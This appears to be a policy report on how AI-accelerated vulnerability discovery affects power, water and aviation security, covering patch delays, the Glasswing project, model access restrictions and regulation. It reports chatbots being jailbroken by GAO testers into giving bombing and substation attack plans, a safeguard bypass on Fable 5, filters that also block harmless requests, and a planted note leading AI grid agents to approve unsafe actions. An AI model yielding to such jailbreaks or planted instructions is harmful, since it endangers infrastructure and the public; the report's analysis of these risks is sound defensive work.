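The finder then tells the maintainers privately and, by convention, waits 90 days before publishing the details. Anthropic is cutting this to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find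 the same flaw. If an attacker had a 1% chance of finding a flaw each day, the chance of finding it would be 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30.

The maintainers write a patch during this time. A model can draft one quickly, but a person still has to check that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated in May, reports that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average may be longer, because the figure presumably leaves out unpatched bugs, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported by then.

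Next, the controller's manufacturer has to notice that its product contains the library, build in the new version and test it. The power company then tries the update on a spare controller, connected to the same kinds of relay and SCADA software it uses in the field. AI can write test cases and read logs, but it can't shorten a test that has to run for a week.

Finally, the company needs a maintenance window, a planned period when the equipment can be out of service. A crew that updates two substations per working day needs 150 working days, or about seven months, to finish all 300. The company could send the update over its network instead, but an intruder might misuse the same connection.

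Suppose confirming a weakness takes two weeks, patching the library takes another two weeks, the manufacturer's work takes two months, the company's tests take one month, and installation takes seven months. The whole process takes about 11 months. If AI made the first two steps instant, it would still take ten months.

### Why utilities wait

Operators often cannot take industrial systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can go unfixed for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water*). Some equipment never gets a patch, because its maker has closed or no longer supports it.

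Rich companies also delay patching. *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey of 1,300 cybersecurity leaders by the security company Chainguard. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 66% said their companies at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unpatched, compared with 27% at companies below $250 million. Smaller companies may report this less often because they know about fewer of their flaws. Larger organisations most often blamed disruption to operations, while smaller ones most often blamed the difficulty of testing patches. Chainguard has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey covered general IT, where patching is usually easier than in a substation.

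Waiting to patch a flaw can be safer than patching it in a hurry. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. Suppose they attack one in 100 of the plants that have an exploited flaw. A plant that leaves a typical flaw unpatched would then have a 0.014% chance of being attacked through it. A hurried patch with a 1% chance of stopping the plant would be about 70 times as likely to cause an outage as the flaw.

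An attack could do more damage than a failed patch, and the case for patching quickly is much stronger if attackers are already using the flaw or can reach the controller from the internet. A utility therefore has to work out which few patches are urgent, and AI could help by matching new flaws against a list of the utility's equipment.

### Defences that do not need a patch

A utility can isolate a vulnerable controller behind a firewall that accepts messages from only one SCADA server. It can also use a one-way link, which lets readings out but no commands in. The flaw remains, but an intruder has to get past the firewall or link first. Isolation fails when someone has forgotten a connection. The utility can use AI to look for forgotten connections, as the attacker did in Monterrey.

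Removing remote access closes the kind of route that hackers used in Ukraine in 2015 and against US water systems in July 2026. But a supplier who could have fixed a fault in 20 minutes from a desk may then have to drive to the site. Staff can instead keep the connection switched off until a supplier needs it, and require a second proof of identity.

Monitoring can give staff time to respond to an intrusion, although it does not prevent one. Traffic on operational technology (OT) networks is repetitive, so a command from an unfamiliar computer stands out more than it would on an office network. An alarm is useful only if someone is there to act on it, including at night.

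Manual operation works even against flaws nobody has found yet, but it is slow without enough staff. If 30 technicians had to cover 300 substations, each would have ten to visit, and customers served by the last ones could wait many hours.

Anthropic also recommends secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logging, because these measures do not depend on any single patch arriving in time.

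### More than 100,000 flaws in one year

VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Cornelißen reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both count CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". But according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, more organisations can now issue identifiers, so some of the extra entries reflect better record-keeping.

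Microsoft's updates show how much work this creates. According to Cisco's research unit Talos, the company fixed about 100 flaws a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited only one of the October flaws, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

Attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but estimates of the increase vary widely:

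- Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the same list at 45% by late November.
- Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*, cites Google figures that show exploitation rising from 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026, or 71%.
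- If VulnCheck's 1.4% share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too.
- The Next Web reports almost no change in the number exploited within 31 days of publication: roughly 200, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

These sources use different lists and periods. Any count of exploited flaws also lags behind discovery, since attackers may not use a flaw published in October until the following year. However, CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck found the delay between publication and exploitation is now much shorter than the earlier average of 120 days.

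These figures don't measure how many routes lead into a power grid. Suppose 2% of the year's 100,000 flaws, or 2,000, are in products that a particular utility owns. If attackers have exploits for 1.4% of those, or 28, and can reach one in ten of the affected machines from outside, about three flaws offer a way in. Those three probably lead to office computers, so the attacker would still have to reach the control network and learn how the equipment works.

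The catalogue also omits some of the easiest ways to break in, because an unchanged default password usually has no CVE. A utility could install every patch published in 2026 and still be vulnerable to the methods used against US water systems that July.

### When the repair causes the outage

On 17 November 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked an outage on the NSA's classified network to patching. He told Fox Business that institutions were patching "because these vulnerabilities have been identified" and that this had happened at the NSA that day. The channel reported that the flaws were in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that researchers had found them with AI over the summer.

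The next day, Clayton told a House committee that the week's failures at Microsoft, the FAA, banks and the NSA were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". That description covers technical changes of any kind, whereas the first statement tied one outage to newly found vulnerabilities. The FAA's ground stop, for example, began with the installation of a network device.

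*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both statements. Its full headline attributes the bank and airline failures to flawed patches, but Clayton did not say that. The public evidence for a link to patching at the NSA is therefore one official's word, and the cause of the bank failures is less certain.

Hurried patching is a plausible cause of failures. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. More patches also cause more failures, even if each patch is as safe as before. If a company installs 200 patches a year and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, it should expect two outages a year. With 400 patches, it should expect four, unless better testing catches some of the faults.

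A utility can limit the damage from a bad patch by updating a backup computer first, running it for a few days and keeping the old software version ready. Updating the main computer and its backup on the same night would be faster, but a bad patch could disable both.

### What have defenders gained?

The clearest gains are at companies that own their code. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two releases earlier. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla's developers as saying they had found no category of flaw that people could discover and the model could not. Mozilla's results are better evidence than a count of findings, because Mozilla judged the flaws itself and released the fixes.

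Other companies report similar results. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its important systems, 400 of them serious. Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

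The dashboard shows how much slower open-source repair has been:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 14% in May, though the May figure covered only serious flaws. There is therefore no sign that patching caught up with the reports over the summer.

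VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. The count covers entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. This probably explains much of the difference. VulnCheck also attributed 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

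Both sets of figures omit repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software. The project could therefore have led to many more than 629 patches, but outsiders cannot check.

There is independent evidence that Glasswing's reports burden maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but many reports now go to maintainers without that review, at the maintainers' request. The firms also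 count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reports duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

#### The Cyber Mission

Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company made this admission when it announced the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term programme to support defenders. The admission is credible because Anthropic has little reason to understate the success of its own project.

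One part of the mission offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect OT. Its 11 founding partners include Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, a major manufacturer of PLCs, so it reaches industrial equipment more directly than Glasswing did at launch. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn what works. It warns that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

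According to an Axios report cited by Constantin, it was unclear how the partners would test fixes without disrupting utilities. Anthropic also had not said who would pay for the computing.

### Utilities without a security team

Glasswing gave priority to organisations whose failure would affect huge numbers of people. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But hackers also attack small operators, such as Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 residents whose water controls were shut down in July.

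At $120,000 a year, a security engineer would cost Braham about $71 per resident, compared with 12 cents in a city of a million. If ten towns of Braham's size shared the engineer, each would pay about $7 per resident but get only a tenth of the engineer's time.

AI tools narrow this gap only partly. A small utility does not have the source code of its controllers, so it cannot search that code for weaknesses as Mozilla did with Firefox. It could ask a model to explain a security warning or check a firewall's settings, but a person would still have to make any change and deal with any fault it caused. Johnson reports that Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. That could help small utilities if the states pass on the support as well as the models.

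For a town like Braham, the best first steps are changing the default passwords, taking the controllers off the internet, and making sure someone can run the pumps by hand, all of which cost little.

### Does AI favour the defender?

Many people in the industry expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the long run. A manufacturer holds the source code, can test a product before selling it, and can remove a flaw for every customer with one patch. Attackers often have only the finished product. The amount of old code is also limited, and Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI models have searched it. But programmers are using AI to write new code faster, which creates new flaws.

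The argument is incomplete for utilities because they have the equipment, while its manufacturer has the code. Suppose a controller has 1,000 flaws and attackers know 100 of them. The manufacturer finds and patches 900, including 90 that the attackers know. Installing the patches reduces the number of flaws the attackers can use at a utility from 100 to 10.

At a utility that does not install the patches, attackers can still use all 100 flaws they know of. They can also compare the old and new versions of the software to learn what the manufacturer fixed, and AI makes this comparison faster. In the worst case, they learn of the other 810 patched flaws and have 910 to choose from. Faster repair by the manufacturer can therefore make a utility that is slow to install patches less safe.

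POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), which presents the equipment maker Siemens Energy's views, contrasts the 15 minutes AI needs to exploit a vulnerability with the months a utility needs to recover. The contrast is real but exaggerated, because exploiting a flaw is only one step in an attack on a plant. Delay is also common outside utilities. A Moody's study, which Poireault's magazine covered in October 2026, found that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

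Defenders probably already have the advantage in browsers and cloud services, where the company that writes the patch can deliver it to users within days. In operational technology (OT), attackers may have the advantage for years, except where operators have isolated the equipment well enough that attackers can't reach most of its flaws.

### What happens when AI agents help run the grid?

Utilities also use AI to operate equipment, which gives attackers something new to deceive. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. The report argues that they should build in protection now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

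They also warn that the grid increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a utility's plan for restarting the grid after a blackout relied on a distant AI model, the blackout might also make the model unavailable.

A common safeguard is to let an AI agent propose an action and have separate software check it against a simulation of the grid. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) shows how both can make the same mistake. Suppose the voltage on a local line must stay below 105% of normal. It is at 104.5%, but an attacker has falsified data from a group of solar farms so that it appears to be 103.5%. The solar farms then ask to export more power, which would raise the voltage by one point. The agent and the checking software both rely on the false data, so they predict 104.5% and approve the request, even though the actual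 voltage would rise to 105.5%.

The usual check for contradictory readings may not catch this, because few other instruments measure the same solar farms.

Xia tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar systems and 1,654 requests, all close to the voltage limit. When an attacker falsified the solar data, an ordinary checker with false-data detection approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia's alternative adds the predicted rise to voltage readings from a few customers' smart meters, which the attacker does not control. In the example, a meter would show 104.5%, so the checker would predict 105.5% and refuse the request. This version approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests.

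The improvement came partly from greater caution, since the new checker also refused 22% of the safe requests. The method itself also helped, beyond any benefit from the smart meter readings. When Xia gave the ordinary method of estimating the grid's state the same readings and adjusted both methods to refuse the same number of safe requests, the ordinary method approved 32% of the unsafe ones and the new method 8%. Against attacks designed to defeat each method, the figures rose to 78% and 20%.

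These rates would be lower in normal operation, because most real requests are further from the limit. The study also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the smart meters. If one company's software handled the meters and the solar data, a single intrusion might corrupt both.

Xia also tested Claude models as the agents. The models often checked the data against the smart meters without being told to, but a planted note or an error in the grid's records could lead them to approve unsafe requests. The new checker blocked nearly all of these requests when the agents could not bypass it.

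When the checker refuses a request, it passes the decision to a human operator. An operator who keeps receiving safe requests may start approving them without looking closely. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. A utility that replaced some control-room staff with agents could lose the people who review these requests and who would have to run the grid by hand if the agents failed.

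## What keeps the strongest models out of attackers' hands?

Developers try to keep attackers from misusing their strongest models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests, checking accounts and limiting who gets access. Governments also test some models before release. These barriers make misuse slower and easier to detect, but none is reliable, and they matter much less once anyone can download an open-weight model of similar skill. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match the strongest models at hacking.

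| Measure in 2026 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| April: Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations | Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 in the same way in June; by November an open-weight model performed about as well on three of AISI's cyber ranges |
| 2 June: executive order on voluntary testing before release | Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models |
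| 12 June: order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government lifted it on 30 June |
| 1 July: stricter filter on Fable 5 | It blocks the bypass that led to the June order in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests |

### Refusals and filters

Training a model to decline dangerous requests does not always work, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Fable 5, which the company released to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A weaker model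 answers the blocked requests instead.

Stronger filters make a public model less useful to defenders for stress testing. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to find flaws in a utility's own software is making the same request as a hacker with a stolen copy of that software, and the classifier cannot detect who owns the code.

Jailbreaks are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one, and suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so it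 can investigate misuse that the filters miss.

### The government audit of four chatbots

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a test of safeguards on chatbots that millions of people use. That spring, GAO staff had covertly sought attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots gave plans for bombings, and the other two gave plans for physical attacks on electrical substations. Each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques.

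These were not hacking plans, and the audit did not cover AI's ability to find software flaws, so it provides no evidence about how well a chatbot could help someone take over a relay. The audit still matters for the grid because a firewall does not protect a transformer from physical damage.

GAO tested each chatbot on only one scenario, and Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the sample was not statistically significant. Even if the four tests had been a random sample, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40%. The testers judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but did not carry them out. Some details were wrong. Lichtenberg reports that one map showed roads in the wrong places.

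OpenAI and Google replied that GAO had tested older versions of their models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from Claude. The audit is good evidence that determined people could beat the safeguards of early 2026, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed against newer ones.

It also doesn't establish how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledged the information was not new, but said the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A timed comparison with people who had only a search engine would show whether the chatbots saved that much time. GAO made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, plans to hold at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027.

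### Identity checks

Developers can use account checks to identify who is making a request, which they can't do with a filter. But few developers know much about most of their users. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Identity checks make filters more effective. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer from each account, so would need about ten accounts per answer. Getting ten accounts is easy if anyone can open one in a minute, but much harder if each requires a different person's passport. However, an identity check does not reveal what a person intends to do, and hackers can steal the accounts of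 people who have passed it.

### Restricting Mythos to chosen organisations

Anthropic has released the Mythos models only to approved organisations. It can supervise a few hundred organisations more closely than millions of users, and can give them a model with fewer filters. This restriction gives defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do, unless attackers steal the model or an approved user's password.

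Restricting access to a model achieves less if the company's competitors sell something similar. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 was available to the public, though with its own safeguards, so an attacker who could get past them might have lost little by not having Mythos Preview.

### The June order and the experts' reply

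On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated the comparison.

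The government used export controls, which govern foreign access to technology, to address a weakness in a filter. The weakness had little to do with nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to withdraw this order. They called the Mythos models "not uniquely good," and many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. Finley reports that the signatories argued it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools away "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

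The letter's two main claims are in tension. If other models are nearly as good as Mythos, both attackers and defenders lose little when it disappears. The argument is stronger as a point about timing, because defenders who had built their work around Mythos had to stop at once, while attackers who used other models could continue. The experts also had a professional interest in keeping their tools, though this does not make them wrong about the other models.

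The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The law firm Steptoe says Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for weaknesses in its own security, work with the government on later launches and report misuse. Anthropic also trained the stricter filter. It says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

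### Government testing before release

Testing a model before release gives officials a chance to find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards while the developer can still fix them. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Trump administration considered making such tests mandatory, as they are for new medicines. President Trump then postponed signing a similar policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

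The executive order he signed on 2 June made the tests voluntary. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the arrangement as a partnership between the government, AI developers and infrastructure providers, in which trusted partners can also get early access.

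Ten days later, the June order against Anthropic showed that the government could still force a company to withdraw a model. Developers may therefore volunteer for tests partly to avoid a sudden ban. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. On 30 June, it promised to expand officials' early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

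Testing has limits. Thousands of hours of test attacks on Fable 5's safeguards did not prevent the bypass that alarmed the government three days after launch. Foreign developers might not take part at all. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July, after people had been able to download it for 22 days.

A month's notice is also too short for most utilities. In the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former CISA employee argues that mandatory vetting, which the administration was then considering, was aimed at "the wrong chokepoint" for operators of critical infrastructure. Another part of the June executive order is closer to what they need. It directs the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws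 and distributing patches, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Utilities would still have to install the patches.

### How long does restriction delay attackers?

All of these barriers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. An attacker would hardly need to remove safeguards from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

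Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the newest open-weight one, then comparing their release dates. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

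How far open-weight models trail the strongest models depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on general benchmarks on 3 December. NIST found that on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Open-weight models seem to trail further on long attacks than on short tasks, and long attacks are closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

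AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about restricted release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. The restriction therefore kept that level of skill, at least on those ranges, from the general public for about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

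Open-weight developers can also delay a public release. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Lee and Barry ranked it as an open-weight model two months later, so the partners' head start was probably short.

### Is that enough time for repairs?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren argues that open-weight progress has overtaken the dispute over Mythos. That goes too far for software that its maker can repair quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after using Mythos Preview, and a five-month delay leaves time for several such releases.

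For utilities, the delay is often too short. In the earlier example of a power company with 300 substations, confirming a flaw, writing the patch and testing it took four months, and installing it took another seven. If a restricted model found the flaw on its first day, the company would have updated about 43 substations after five months and 129 after seven, leaving 171 with the flaw. With three crews instead of one, the company would finish in a little over six months.

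Once a comparable open-weight model appeared, attackers would still have to search for the flaw in this example, reach the equipment and learn how to cause a physical effect. But a published patch can help them search. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. A utility that takes months to install a patch gives attackers much longer to turn it into an exploit.

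Each restricted release gives defenders another few months, but any serious flaws they don't repair in that time will still be there when the next model finds more. Restriction therefore most helps utilities that use the time for measures they can finish quickly, such as isolating controllers and closing unused remote connections.

### What must grid and aviation operators do?

Security rules sometimes require utilities to fix weaknesses, which restricting access to AI models does not. In North America, NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are mandatory for companies that run the bulk grid, roughly the lines and stations operating at 100,000 volts or more. In the United States, fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

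For their more important control systems, these companies have to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. Allowing this time is sensible because a hurried patch can cause an outage, but a company can follow the rule and still leave a flaw in place for months. A separate standard for physical attacks requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could start a cascading failure and to plan how to protect them.

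The European Union's NIS2 directive covers more sectors, including energy, water and air traffic control. Organisations must manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline, so the duties took effect at different times.

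Since February 2026, the EU has required airlines and air traffic services to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. In 2023, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered certain airports and airlines to separate their critical networks, monitor them for intruders and install patches.

The FAA runs American air traffic control itself, so it has to follow CISA's binding directives for civilian agencies. The June executive order required CISA to issue more of these directives to speed up the defence of federal systems. Rushed work is also dangerous, as with the installation behind the November ground stop, so any deadline a directive sets for changes should leave time to test them.

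The US framework for government and industry to work together on infrastructure security is less settled. The Trump administration scrapped the previous framework in 2025, angering experts and operators, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed a new one in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Because the new framework is still a proposal, it does not yet require utilities to do anything.

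#### The gap for small utilities

Many of the easiest targets fall outside these rules. NERC's standards leave out most local distribution lines and rooftop solar systems. A 2018 US law requires water systems to assess their risks, including cyber risks, only if they serve more than 3,300 people. In July, hackers shut down the water controls in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700. NIS2 exempts most organisations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

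Extending every rule to small utilities would not help much if they could not afford the staff to comply. Rules for manufacturers could protect small utilities at lower cost. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most new digital products to have secure default settings, so a town would not need a security engineer to get a safer controller. But industrial equipment often lasts more than ten years, so towns will keep using older controllers long after the rule takes effect.

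### Prevention or resilience?

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting chief, has argued that major disruptions to critical infrastructure are inevitable. According to Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, US strategy has moved in recent years from preventing attacks towards resilience, which means keeping essential services running and restoring the rest quickly.

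The evidence mostly supports this change for power grids. Manual controls and spare equipment help after a storm, a bad patch or an attack, regardless of which model the attacker used. Faster recovery can also reduce costs by a larger percentage than it reduces outage time. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, restoring most of the power a week sooner cut the cost by 55%. Defenders would have to make the three-week blackout less than half as likely to reduce the expected loss by the same amount through prevention.

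Resilience helps less when the harm cannot be undone. Airlines can rebook stranded passengers, but no recovery plan reverses a collision, so false information in air traffic control must be prevented. A utility that has kept its default passwords should not be excused because the threat is called "inevitable", since changing them is also a form of prevention.

Utilities cannot control who gets an AI model, so they should plan for attackers to get strong ones after a delay. If that delay stays at four to seven months, then by July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as the best public models of December 2026.
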